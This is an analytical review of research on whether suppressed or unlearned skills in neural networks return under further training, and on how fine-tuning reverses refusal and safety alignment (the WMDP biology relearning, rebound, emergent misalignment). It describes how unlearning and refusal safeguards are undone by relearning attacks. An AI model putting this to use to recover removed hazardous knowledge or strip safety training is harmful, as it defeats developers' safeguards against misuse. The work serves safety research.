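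In the web-text test, at least one comparison gave a ratio below one, meaning that a model once trained on agreement needed more tokens to relearn it than a never-taught model starting from the same score. Having learned a skill doesn't guarantee faster relearning. This was the only one of the three tests to use ordinary English, and it used the largest models. Its results don't support extending the chess result, in which unlearned models regained a skill 5 to 20 times as fast as filtered models learned it, to every skill in a language model.

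However, the removal of agreement was only partly successful. A never-taught model gave the right verb form 50 to 51 percent of the probability, which is no better than chance. Turning off the training signal lowered the taught models' figure to between 65 and 74 percent, and gradient ascent lowered it to between 61 and 70 percent. The control had to learn a fair amount about agreement to match those starting scores, so it was no longer really a never-taught model when the counting began.

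Agreement also takes little training to learn. The never-taught models reached the target of 85 percent with 1.8 to 2.6 percent of the tokens that a model starting from random weights needs, so earlier teaching could save few tokens. Marosi and Antal conclude that the advantage depended on how far removal had lowered the skill. That is plausible, but the three tests differ in several other ways, and seven comparisons are too few to settle it.

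The experiment also shows that a skill can be hard to remove from a model of ordinary text. Marosi and Antal first applied gradient ascent to the verb itself, as they had with chess moves. This made both "is" and "are" less likely but hardly affected the choice between them, which was still right more than 87 percent of the time. They had to train against that choice directly to lower its accuracy.

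### Skills that come back without any examples

The chess models had 30 warm-up steps of ordinary training on other moves before they again received the training signal for replies to check. Within 12 steps, the models that had undergone gradient ascent had largely recovered. Marosi and Antal added up the probability that each model gave to legal replies and to moves that left the king in danger, and measured the share on legal replies. That share rose to between 81 and 91 percent in the gradient-ascent models and changed by less than three percentage points in the never-taught models.

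Those 12 steps contained no training signal for replies to check. The replies still appeared in the games the models were given, but the never-taught models were given them too and gained almost nothing. So the skill must have survived gradient ascent, and an attacker could have uncovered it with ordinary chess training, without any examples of the skill.

Whether a suppressed skill comes back by itself depends on the method and the skill. After the RMU-like method, the molecule models gave the correct closing digit a probability of 0.09 to 0.14. Further training without that digit lowered this to about 0.01, and after 240 more steps it was still no higher than 0.09. Yet the same models recovered within a few updates once training included the digit again, so a skill can be quick to relearn even if it doesn't come back by itself.

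In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues ran a similar experiment with small image classifiers. Because the networks were small, the researchers could retrain one from scratch without the images it was supposed to forget, which gave them an especially clean control. The forget set was the least typical tenth of the aeroplane photographs, 500 in all.

Several of the unlearning methods reduced accuracy on these photographs to around 50 percent, close to the retrained network's. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on the retain set alone, which included none of the 500. The unlearned networks' accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose to almost 100 percent, while the retrained network's stayed at about 50. When they instead chose 500 unusual photographs from all ten classes, the retrained network did much worse on them, but many of the unlearned networks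 again recovered almost completely.

The test needed unusual photographs because a network can recognise a typical photograph of an aeroplane it has never seen, having seen many similar ones. When Siddiqui and colleagues made the networks forget typical photographs, the retrained network already classified almost all of them correctly, so the test couldn't distinguish memory from generalisation. Even with unusual photographs, fine-tuning on new photographs of the same classes restored somewhat less than fine-tuning on the original retain set, so part of the effect may come from revisiting material that the network had learned together with the forgotten photographs.

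The networks that resisted recovery best were generally those whose weights had moved furthest from the original. Siddiqui and colleagues measured this as the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights,

$$\lVert \theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}} \rVert_2.$$

This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that a network with the right outputs but weights derived from the full model still relearned quickly. But the networks that moved furthest also tended to be less accurate on new photographs, so general damage may explain some of their resistance to relearning.

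### A worse start and a faster return

Rathi and Radford compared unlearned models with filtered ones. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, some on data with the medical content filtered out. They applied RMU to models trained on unfiltered data, using medical articles as the forget set and Project Gutenberg books as the retain set. Then they fine-tuned the filtered and unlearned models on medical articles until each predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model without unlearning did. For each model, they chose the learning rate that reached this level in the fewest steps, as a competent attacker would.

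The training data was filtered in three ways. Document filtering removed whole documents that a classifier judged to be medical. Loss masking kept the documents but gave no training signal for predicting their medical words. Token removal also replaced those words with a marker, so they never appeared in the model's input.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to learn the skill, the one with loss masking 3 times as many, and the one with token removal 13 times as many. RMU's effectiveness also fell faster than filtering's as the models grew, so the difference might be larger at the sizes that companies deploy.

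Differences between the controls probably explain much of the wide range. Document filtering can miss a medical sentence in an otherwise unrelated document, and with loss masking the model still reads medical words as context. Both kinds of control therefore learn some medicine, which makes the savings look smaller. Token removal comes closest to producing a model that was never taught medicine, but it may make the savings look too large. It slightly lowered performance in biology, which can help a model learn medicine, so part of the factor of 13 may come from biology knowledge that the control should have had.

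Rathi and Radford didn't match the models' starting points. The RMU model began with a much higher loss on medical text than any of the filtered models, but fine-tuning brought its loss down steeply almost at once. It overtook them from a worse starting point, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it had simply forgotten more. The mismatch makes its faster recovery more convincing, and it also suggests that a low score after suppression is a poor guide to how long relearning will take.

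The experiment tested only one unlearning method, and medicine is a broad subject that overlaps with many others. But the result is consistent with those of the chess and arithmetic experiments, at a larger scale and with the kind of text that companies use.

### Savings that shrink or disappear

How much a model keeps of what it once learned varies. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, found much smaller savings in speech recognition. They wanted to imitate how children adopted abroad lose their first language. In their main example, a network of 109 million parameters learned to transcribe German and then trained only on French, without any deliberate attempt to make it unlearn German.

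To check that the network had lost its German, the researchers connected its listening stage to the writing stage it had used for German. It predicted 25.9 percent of the word pieces correctly, hardly more than the 25.4 percent it got with shuffled input, which made the sound useless. The French training continued long after the network reached this point.

When German training resumed, the network reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than networks trained only on French (95 percent confidence interval, 12.3 to 16.2 percent). Plantinga and colleagues also compared it with networks that had learned English before French, and it needed 12.8 percent fewer steps than those. Most of the advantage therefore came from having learned German specifically, rather than from having learned any language before French.

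They traced the advantage to the first few layers, which process audio before the network sorts it into speech sounds such as vowels and consonants. When they swapped layers between the German–French and French-only networks, swapping the first layers shrank the advantage most. The German–French networks had probably kept a rough sensitivity to the sounds of German but little of the language built on it. The French-only networks needed about 1.17 times as many steps as the German–French ones, whereas the never-taught models in the chess experiment needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens.

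The difference may be because the speech network trained on other material for so long. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined this with an artificial grammar in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. Each symbol in the grammar expands into one of six possible pairs of symbols on the level below, so four levels of expansion give a sequence of 16 tokens. A small language model learned the full grammar and then trained on sequences that used only three of the six pairs. It soon stopped producing the other three, although training penalised them only by leaving them out.

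For a long time afterwards, the model could still make sense of the missing pairs when they appeared in its input. This ability only declined after orders of magnitude more training. Luo and colleagues argue that different forces drive the two changes. The change in output comes from a steady push in one direction, so after $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the weights have moved a distance proportional to $\eta t$. The features that the model uses to interpret the missing pairs change only because of random differences between batches of training data. Those differences partly cancel out, and the distance grows in proportion to $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to cover a given distance is then

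$$t_{\text{output}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{features}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}.$$

If the learning rate is ten times smaller, suppression should take ten times as long, and losing the features should take a hundred times as long. Measurements at three learning rates matched both predictions. If the same holds for unlearning, brief training at a low learning rate would change a model's answers long before it erased the features behind them.

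They then trained the model on the full grammar again and counted the steps until it used the missing pairs almost as often as it should. After a short period of suppression, it relearned the pairs on the three upper levels faster than a network with random weights learned them. This advantage shrank as the suppression lasted longer. After the longest period, the model was faster than the random network only on the top level and slower on the other three. It was slower on the lowest level no matter how brief the suppression had been.

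Part of the explanation is that the model has to undo the suppression as well as rebuild whatever it has lost. Relearning began to take longer while the features were still intact, evidently because continued training kept making the missing pairs less probable. On the lowest level, a random network learns the pairs in so few steps that undoing the suppression takes longer than learning them from scratch.

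This does not prove, however, that suppressed models can be slower to learn a skill than models that never had it. Luo and colleagues compared the suppressed model with an untrained network. A proper control would have trained on the three remaining pairs from the start and learned that the other three never occur, so it would have had the same sort of habit to undo. The relearning test also used only one random seed.

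A model that had learned English and French showed a similar pattern when it was then trained on English alone. It soon stopped writing French. If French was returned to the training data within roughly the first 100 steps of English-only training, it came back immediately. After that, the model relearned it much less readily. An English–Turkish model gave similar results, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on the two languages being closely related.

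Image generators provide a case of slower relearning with a proper control. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, made one small model forget how to draw the digit 1 and another forget how to generate male faces. For each, they also trained a control that had never seen the forgotten images. They trained every model on 20 of those images for 50 steps, then counted how many of its pictures showed the forgotten digit or a male face. Their measure was

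$$R = \frac{\text{change in the unlearned model's share of such pictures}}{\text{change in the control's share}},$$

so a value above 1 means that the unlearned model regained more than the control learned.

For male faces, $R$ was between 1.33 and 1.53, depending on the unlearning method. For the digit 1, it was between 0 and 0.32, so the unlearned models regained less than a third of what the control learned in the same 50 steps. The value of 0 came from gradient ascent, which had ruined the model's images. But $R$ was also low, between 0.27 and 0.29, for three methods that left image quality almost unchanged, so general damage can't account for the whole result.

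Mandal and Gottwald conclude that resistance to relearning depends strongly on the data, but they don't explain why the digit and the faces differ so much. A 1 is about the simplest thing such a model can draw, and perhaps, like the lowest level of the grammar, it is easier to learn from scratch than to recover after suppression. Each value comes from a single run with 128 generated pictures, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The values also measure how much a model regained in 50 steps, not how long a full recovery would take.

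## Comparisons with the model before suppression

Suppressed models relearn a skill faster than controls that were never taught it, but showing that suppression itself helped requires a comparison with the original model. The strict claim is that, given the same further training, a suppressed model learns the skill faster than the original or ends up better at it. If that were true, an attacker who could choose between the two models would have a reason to pick the suppressed one.

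### What a fair test needs

Let $S_0(t)$ be the original's score after $t$ steps of further training, and $S_s(t)$ the suppressed model's score after the same steps. Suppression has lowered the score, so $S_s(0) < S_0(0)$. The strict claim therefore requires the suppressed model to overtake:

$$S_s(t) > S_0(t) \quad \text{for some } t > 0.$$

The suppressed model and the original need identical further training, with the same data in the same order and the same choice of learning rates. Xu and colleagues' original model didn't get this training. The target score also has to be higher than the original's score. Experimenters need several random seeds, because chance alone will put one of two equally good models slightly ahead. They also need the full learning curves, because a single measurement could come before the suppressed model overtakes the original, or after both have stopped improving.

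Even if the suppressed model clearly learned the capability more easily than the original, suppression might not be the cause. For instance, training on a retain set of ordinary biology papers could itself prepare a model to learn hazardous biology. Testing a copy of the original that received only the retain-set training would help separate the two effects.

Overtaking is possible in principle, as the toy network with two weights shows. Its output for an input of 1 is $ab$. Suppose the original has $a = 0.2$ and $b = 5$, so it outputs 1, and further training aims for 1.2. If $b$ stays fixed and the steps are small, the time needed to reduce the error from $e$ to $\varepsilon$ is

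$$T = \frac{1}{b^2} \ln \frac{e}{\varepsilon},$$

measured in steps times the learning rate. The original starts with an error of 0.2 and gets it down to 0.01 at $T = 0.12$. If suppression sets $a$ to zero and leaves $b$ alone, the error starts at 1.2 and $T$ rises to 0.19. This model passes through the original's starting point on its way and can never catch up. But if suppression also happens to double $b$, then $T$ falls to 0.05 and the suppressed model wins easily. So hiding the skill isn't enough. In this network, suppression helps only if it also changes the weight that sets the speed of learning.

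### A secret recovered in one step

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, report a result that appears to match the strict claim. They trained a tiny language model (810,496 parameters) on text containing a secret sentence until it completed the sentence with probability 1.000. They then edited the model to suppress the secret. One edit changed only the "value" weights, which determine the information that one part of the model passes on, and lowered the secret's probability to about 3.5 in a million.

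The relearning test measured how many steps of training on the secret itself the edited models and the unedited one each needed before the secret's probability exceeded 0.90.

| Weights edited | Steps to exceed 0.90 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value | 1 |
| Embedding | 2 |
| Feedforward | 3 |
| Value and feedforward | 3 |

The model with edited value weights needed one step, and the unedited model needed two. But the unedited model already gave the secret a probability of 1.000, so it should have needed none. Rupa and Andy don't explain the two steps. Perhaps the first update was large enough to lower that probability, and the second restored it. In that case, the count doesn't measure how quickly the unedited model learns.

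A gap of one step is also the smallest this test can register, and the step counts come from single runs. Training was faster than with no edit after one of the four edits, equally fast after another and slower after the other two, which is about what one would expect if editing made no difference. The underlying problem is that a model that already recites a sentence with near certainty has almost no room to improve, and a lower threshold or more seeds wouldn't fix that.

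Rupa and Andy conclude only that none of the edits makes the secret hard to relearn, and the table supports that. They also fine-tuned the models on background text that never included the secret. The edited model's probability for the secret stayed below 0.0026 for all 50 steps, while the unedited model's was 0.99998 after the first step. An attacker who didn't know the secret would therefore much prefer the unedited model, and wouldn't need either model if they already had the secret to train on.

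### Attacking the original alongside the unlearned models

A more informative comparison comes from McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. They introduced an unlearning method called K-FADE, which updates the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}_F(\theta).$$

Raising $\mathcal{L}_F$ makes the text in the forget set less likely. The matrix $G$ measures how strongly a change in the weights would alter the model's outputs on the retain set, so multiplying by its inverse favours changes that barely affect those outputs.

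Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B answered 64.3 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Unlearning lowered this to 30.1 percent with K-FADE, 30.4 percent with RMU and 29.8 percent with ELM, a method that steers the model towards harmless text on the forbidden subject.

They then fine-tuned all three unlearned models, and the original as a control, on Wikipedia text, ordinary papers on biology and virology, or a small part of the hazardous forget set. Each run lasted 200 steps, with eight passages per step. The unlearned models regained nearly all of their lost performance. Wikipedia text alone brought the RMU and ELM models back to the original's score. The K-FADE model resisted Wikipedia text better, but training on the biology and virology papers still undid its unlearning.

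McKinney and colleagues describe a return to the original level, with no improvement beyond it. That counts against a large advantage from suppression, though it can't exclude a small one. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so if the errors were independent, the difference between two scores would have one of about 1.8. A lead of three points could then be chance. (All the models answer the same questions, so comparing them question by question would be more sensitive.)

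The test also stopped at 200 steps, and the final scores don't show whether the unlearned models were still improving. The experiment already had the right control, so training for longer on the hazardous papers, scoring the models every 20 steps and repeating the run with a few seeds would have brought it close to a test of the strict claim.

McKinney and colleagues also carried out part of the alternative design, which removes the skill from both models after relearning and then times their recoveries. They took the change in weights that unlearning had produced and added it again to fine-tuned models. This lowered the biology score again, even in models fine-tuned on the forget set, and K-FADE's change worked best. They did not time a second recovery, because their aim was to show that a company could cheaply restore unlearning after customers fine-tune a model.

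### When a more robust model recovers faster

One attempt to make unlearned models more robust also made the suppressed knowledge easier to recover. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied harmless questions that contain a word from the forget set. They took a set of general-knowledge questions and replaced one wrong answer in each with the name of the virus SARS-CoV-2. This shouldn't make a question harder, and the original model scored about the same as before, but the RMU model's accuracy fell from 56.8 to 47.3 percent.

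Their remedy adds a little random noise to the activations that the model learns to reproduce on the retain set, to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances. This raised the RMU model's accuracy on the altered questions to 52.3 percent. But after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, the models trained with noise generally regained more hazardous knowledge than those trained without it. They also appeared to relearn faster from the forget set, in tests with 5 to 1,000 examples.

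Dang and colleagues suggest that the noise smooths the loss, so each training example gives a clearer signal about which way to move the weights. They argue for this by analogy with other work and didn't test it directly. The noise may also have weakened the suppression slightly from the start, which could explain part of the effect. With all nine unlearning methods they tried, the version with noise began with a score on hazardous biology 0.3 to 5.3 points higher than the version without it.

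The faster recovery is relative to other suppressed models. After the Wikipedia training, both versions remained well below the original model. The result can help a developer choose between unlearning methods, but an attacker would still do better with the original.

Oddly, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text fully restored McKinney and colleagues' RMU model but only partly restored Dang and colleagues'. Differences in the fine-tuning may explain this. McKinney and colleagues updated all the weights, while Dang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The two groups also used different copies of RMU. If such details matter this much, the original model's score under one fine-tuning procedure can't serve as the baseline for a suppressed model trained under another.

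Dang and colleagues also found that training only on the cybersecurity part of the forget set brought back biology knowledge, so some of the recovery came from lifting a suppression that the two subjects shared. The original model has no suppression to lift. A steep rise in a suppressed model's score during the first few training steps therefore doesn't show that it learns biology faster than the original would.

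Recovered models sometimes score slightly above the original. When Dang and colleagues removed the directions associated with unlearning from a model unlearned with a variant of RMU, it scored 64.8 percent on hazardous biology, compared with 64.5 percent for the original. The difference is about four questions out of 1,273, well within chance variation. Removing the directions involved no further training, so the result doesn't show how quickly the model would relearn.

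### Relearned models that stay behind

Other suppressed models remain worse than the original even after relearning. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) used unlearning to make a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model worse at Python, so that people could practise teaching it. They used unlearning because a model that only role-plays a beginner tends to slip back into expert answers.

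Song and colleagues made a model unlearn between 10 and 50 percent of the multiple-choice questions on 16 programming topics by training it towards plausible wrong answers. The original model answered about 85 percent correctly. Accuracy fell to about 75 percent when the model unlearned the smallest share of questions, and below 50 percent for the two largest shares. Song and colleagues then trained the unlearned model on the correct answers to the questions it had unlearned. Its accuracy rose substantially but didn't return to the original level, and the shortfall was larger when it had unlearned 30 percent or more of the questions.

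The relearned model had just been trained on Python questions, while the original received no further training. That should have favoured the relearned model, yet it still did worse. Each setting was run with five seeds, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. It may reflect lasting damage, or relearning may have stopped too early. The unlearning method probably matters too, since a model trained towards wrong answers has to unlearn them before it can give the right ones.

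In a second form of relearning, a stronger language model generated explanations of the unlearned model's mistakes, and the unlearned model trained on them. This gave steadier gains than training on the answers alone, especially after lighter unlearning. How far the relearned model falls short of the original therefore depends partly on the quality of the explanations, and a fair test would have to give the original model the same kind of training.

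Deeb and Roger gave the original model the same training as their unlearned models, but their test used facts left out of that training, so it can't show which model learns new material faster.

None of these experiments meets the full standard. McKinney and colleagues come closest, because they fine-tuned the original model in the same way as the suppressed one, but their comparison shows at best a rough tie. The strict claim remains unproven, and the most directly relevant results give little reason to expect a large effect.

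### Forgetting on purpose

The evidence that forgetting can help learning is better when forgetting is part of the training method. *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (2022) describes methods that alternate between training a network and deliberately destroying part of what it has learned, for instance by resetting its later layers to random weights. After several rounds, image classifiers can recognise new pictures better than networks trained without interruption.

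The proposed mechanism is selective forgetting. A network trained on a small set of pictures learns some generally useful features and memorises some peculiarities of individual pictures. If a reset destroys more of the peculiarities than of the useful features, each new round of training starts with a larger share of useful features. Features that stay useful as conditions change grow stronger, while the network has to relearn the accidental ones each time.

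*Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* (2023) reset a language model's embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, at regular intervals during pre-training. The rest of the network therefore had to adjust repeatedly to new embeddings. When later given new embeddings for another language, the model learned faster than one with ordinary pre-training. It also did better when little text was available, particularly for languages distant from English.

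In both cases the network goes through the cycle many times, and in the second it benefits from practice at recovering. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, found something similar without resetting anything. They trained a network to answer yes-or-no questions about pictures of coloured shapes, such as whether a picture contained a red object. Each of the ten stages introduced a new question, mixed in practice on the old ones, and continued until the network reached 95 percent accuracy on all of them.

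The more often the network had trained on a question, the less retraining it needed when a new one disturbed its performance. If $N_k$ is the number of training examples needed the $k$th time, the curves roughly followed a power law,

$$N_k \approx N_1 k^{-\alpha},$$

with $\alpha$ above zero. Forgetting slowed down as well. At the start of each stage, Davidson and Mozer copied the network, trained the copy on the new question alone and watched its accuracy on the old ones fall. The fall was slower for questions it had practised more often.

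These results don't show that forgetting helped, because each round of retraining also added practice, which alone could explain both. Separating the effects of forgetting and practice would require a network with just as much practice on the first question but no disturbance in between. Learning the second question also strongly disrupted what the network had learned of the first, and took longer than learning the first had. Steady improvement began only with the third question. A developer who suppresses a skill once, after pre-training, is in a situation closer to that early stage than to the later improvement.

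Resetting layers or embeddings therefore has only a limited resemblance to unlearning. A reset removes part of the network regardless of subject, and further training then covers everything the network is meant to do. Unlearning targets one skill, usually once, and tries to leave everything else alone. It could still help later learning if it removed memorised quirks and spared the features that make the skill work. But methods such as gradient ascent and RMU are designed to make the skill fail, and their objectives include nothing to preserve those features while removing the quirks.

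## Undoing refusal and alignment training

Unlike gradient ascent and RMU, refusal training usually leaves most of the skill in place, so fine-tuning that undoes refusal training mainly stops the model from refusing to use the skill. This may happen far more quickly than relearning a lost skill would.

Test scores can hide this difference. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $c$ of the questions on a test, refuses a share $r$ of them regardless of what it knows, and gets no credit for refusing. Its score is

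$$(1-r)\,c.$$

With $c = 0.7$ and $r = 0.6$, the score is 28 percent. If fine-tuning stops the refusals, the score rises to 70 percent, although the model has learned nothing new. Refusals can therefore hide how much a model could do in areas such as biosecurity, which is one reason developers make "helpful-only" models, trained to comply with every request.

Willingness and skill aren't always easy to separate, since refusal training also lowered Zephyr-7B's score on Łucki and colleagues' multiple-choice test, where refusals didn't count as errors. Still, a refusing model's quick recovery is weak evidence of how fast a model can relearn something it has lost.

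### Resistance and rebound

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) claim that more heavily aligned models return faster to their pre-trained behaviour under reverse fine-tuning, an effect they call rebound. They use "elasticity" to cover both rebound and resistance, the tendency of a pre-trained model to keep its original distribution of outputs. They use "inverse alignment" for cases where a dataset much smaller than the alignment dataset is enough to bring the model back to within a stated distance of the base model.

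To test models' resistance to fine-tuning, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved each one at three points during training. They collected answers from each saved version, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers (forward) and later versions on earlier versions' answers (backward). Training loss was lower for backward training in all 27 comparisons across three datasets, by 0.0002 to about 0.1.

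The results are consistent, but the two losses come from different texts, so lower loss on the earlier answers could simply mean that those answers are easier for any model to predict. A second test partly addresses this objection by using a measure based on KL divergence instead of loss. This measure was also lower in the reverse direction, at 0.28 versus 0.46 in one comparison.

### The compression argument

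Ji and colleagues explain elasticity by treating a language model as a program for compressing text. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a text that the model gives probability $p$, so likely texts get short codes. Training that lowers the loss also shortens the average code.

They then imagine one model compressing three datasets together: the pre-training data $D_p$, the much smaller alignment data $D_a$, and a still smaller set $D_t$ from later fine-tuning. They draw the possible texts as a tree that branches at every token, and assume that a model captures only the top layers, with larger models reaching deeper. Let $\gamma_p$ and $\gamma_a$ be the average code lengths, suitably normalised, for the pre-training and alignment data. Their theorem states that

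$$\frac{d\gamma_a}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(-k\,\frac{d\gamma_p}{dl}\right), \qquad l = \frac{|D_t|}{|D_a|}, \quad k = \frac{|D_p|}{|D_a|}.$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "of the same order as". As fine-tuning data is added, the fit to the alignment data worsens about $k$ times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data improves, and $k$ is very large.

The factor $k$ comes from the difference in size between the two datasets. A model fitted to the pooled data already gives the shortest total code length, so a slight shift leaves that total almost unchanged. If the shift shortens the code for the large dataset, it lengthens the code for the small one by nearly the same amount. That increase is spread over far fewer texts, so the change per text is larger.

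Suppose, for illustration, that the pre-training data has 1,000 answers to harmful requests, of which 800 comply and 200 refuse. The alignment data adds 10 refusals, and later fine-tuning adds one compliant answer. The code for each alignment refusal then gets about 0.0014 bits longer, while the average code for the pre-training answers gets about 0.000014 bits shorter, a change about a hundredth as large.

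In this example, alignment is undone because the new answer resembles most of the pre-training answers. If the new data resembled neither the pre-training data nor the alignment data, the trade-off alone would not determine which of the two the model fit less well afterward. In an early version of the theorem, the fit to both datasets got worse. The version on the project page from Peking University adds the assumption that one part of the pre-training data is distributed like the alignment data and another part like the fine-tuning data. That seems reasonable for unsafe text, which is common on the internet, but it means the small size of the alignment dataset isn't the only reason alignment is undone.

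A larger problem is that the theorem pools the data as if the order of training didn't matter. In the example, alignment raises the share of harmful requests that the pooled model refuses from 20 percent to only 20.8 percent, so the theorem describes a model that was hardly aligned. Real alignment also uses a tiny share of the data, but it changes behaviour much more because it comes last.

The argument also doesn't lead directly to rebound. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs in a row, with the size of each dataset as its stiffness, so the small alignment set gives way first. But ten times as much safe data should then make a stiffer spring, which gives way less. They explain rebound by how far alignment has stretched the model away from pre-training, since a longer stretch produces a stronger pull. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger. The proof also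 assumes that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

### Faster falls and crossing curves

In the rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues trained copies of two base models, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B, on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 "positive" examples, then trained each copy on between 100 and 2,000 "negative" ones. In one task, the models continued film reviews from IMDb, and the score was the share of continuations that a classifier judged positive. In the other, they answered prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe answers, and another model scored the safety of their replies.

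For models with more positive training, scores fell faster over the first few negative examples, then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast fall to rebound and the levelling off to resistance, as the models approach their pre-trained behaviour.

A faster fall is weak evidence, though. Suppose two scores decay towards the same floor of 0.2 at the same rate, one from 0.9 and the other from 0.7:

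$$s_1(t) = 0.2 + 0.7e^{-t/\tau}, \qquad s_2(t) = 0.2 + 0.5e^{-t/\tau}.$$

The first score initially falls 1.4 times as fast, but only because it starts further above the floor. The gap between the scores is $0.2e^{-t/\tau}$, which shrinks but never reaches zero, so the more aligned model stays safer throughout and takes longer to fall to any given score above the floor. The curves would have to cross to show that more alignment left less protection.

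Ji and colleagues report that, in both tasks and with both models, the copies trained on more positive data start out better and end up worse after negative training. They report the same pattern for Llama2-7B on film reviews when any of four preference-based methods replaces ordinary fine-tuning in the negative stage. The positive stage was always ordinary fine-tuning, so these results don't show whether alignment by those methods would be equally fragile.

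Ji and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between each safety-trained model and its base model, then counted how many unsafe examples it took to bring that divergence below 0.01.

| Safe examples | Llama2-7B: distance from base | Llama2-7B: unsafe examples needed | Gemma-2B: distance from base | Gemma-2B: unsafe examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 961 | 0.18 | 923 |
| 2,000 | 0.22 | 844 | 0.21 | 853 |
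| 5,000 | 0.26 | 801 | 0.24 | 709 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 729 | 0.25 | 598 |

The models with the most safe training started furthest from the base model but returned to it first, so at some point they must have become closer to it than the others. If every model's distance had shrunk exponentially at the same rate, Llama2-7B would have needed about 1,040 unsafe examples to return after 10,000 safe ones, instead of 729. This is the best evidence for rebound, because starting further away can't explain returning sooner.

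This evidence comes only from small base models with at most 10,000 alignment examples, and the table gives one number per setting without showing variation across repeated runs. Undoing alignment built with 1,000 safe examples took almost as many unsafe ones, so the imbalance between building alignment and undoing it appeared only with more safe data. Most of that extra data also had little effect, since ten times as many examples moved Llama2-7B only from 0.21 to 0.27.

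The first stage of training may have taught something besides safety. Training on ten thousand positive film reviews also teaches a model to write film reviews, which could help it learn negative ones faster. Ji and colleagues reject ordinary transfer learning as an explanation, partly because the two kinds of data push the outputs in opposite directions, but the reviews still share a subject and a format. The shared format explains the scores better than it explains the distances, because a model that kept the new format would stay some distance from its base. A control trained on the same number of neutral reviews would help test this explanation.

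The pattern also appeared when negative training came first and positive training second, so rebound isn't specific to harmful behaviour. An attacker who wants the base model's behaviour would still do better to start with the base model, which already has that behaviour before any unsafe training.

The evidence for an effect of size is weaker. Among Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. TinyLlama models showed a similar pattern as pre-training data grew from 2 to 3 trillion tokens, but the outputs of a model trained on only 0.1 trillion hardly changed as the negative data increased. In these comparisons, Ji and colleagues report that the score curves fell more steeply, but not that they crossed, so differences in starting scores could explain much of the result.

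### Alignment dynamics in 2026

A newer theory describes how alignment changes from one update to the next. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, define an alignment score $S$ as the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest case, each answer is a single token and training on one token has no side effects on the others. One update with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the score by approximately

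$$\Delta S = \eta\, S(1-S)\left[(\pi^+ - \pi^-)\cdot p \;-\; S\sum_i (\pi_i^+)^2 + (1-S)\sum_i (\pi_i^-)^2\right].$$

Here $\pi^+$ is the model's distribution over aligned answers, $\pi^-$ is its distribution over all other answers, and $p$ is the distribution of the training data. Huang and colleagues call the first term in the brackets the driving force, because it depends on what the training data favours. They call the other two terms together the rebound force.

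The sums of squares measure how narrow the model's answers are. The first sum is 1 if all the aligned answers are one stock refusal, and 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten. At $S = 0.9$, with unaligned answers spread very thinly, the rebound force is therefore about −0.9 for the single refusal and −0.09 for the ten. The theory predicts that a narrow set of refusals will be easier to undo.

Calling this a rebound force can mislead, because a model doesn't drift back by itself. If the training data matches the model's current outputs, the two forces cancel exactly. The formula also has no term for the pre-trained model. The force pushes against whatever the model currently does most, aligned or not, and pre-training matters only through the state it left the model in. The change also slows near the extremes because of the factor $S(1-S)$, which is 0.09 at $S = 0.9$ and about 0.01 at $S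 = 0.99$. In this simple case, a higher alignment score therefore doesn't always mean a faster initial fall.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, with three random seeds. They first trained the models on safe answers to BeaverTails prompts for varying lengths of time, then on unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level, however long the safe training had lasted. They found the same for sentiment and for "emergent misalignment", where training on bad advice in a narrow area makes a model behave badly more broadly. A few steps of training on good advice largely removed the bad behaviour.

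Huang and colleagues replicate the fragility that Ji and colleagues found, but not the claim that deeper alignment reverses faster. They use "rebound" to mean the return itself, and say it is rapid regardless of how long the first stage lasted. They don't report that the longer-trained models ended up less safe, which a crossing would require.

Their test of narrow training accounts better for unequal starting scores because it compares models at the same safety rate. They trained models to refuse harmful requests with one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, ordinary written refusals, or refusals rewritten in ten styles. Models with narrower training lost safety faster, whether the later training used unsafe answers or Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The written refusals presumably also differed from the stock sentences in length and content, so comparing one stock sentence with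 ten is the cleanest test of variety alone.

Huang and colleagues found an effect closer to savings. They trained models on safe answers, reversed the training until the safety rate was within half a percentage point of its starting level, and then trained on safe answers again. The longer the first round of safety training had lasted, the faster the models regained safety in the second. The researchers call this rehearsal priming. Likewise, models that had learned misaligned behaviour and then apparently lost it recovered it within a few steps of renewed training on bad advice.

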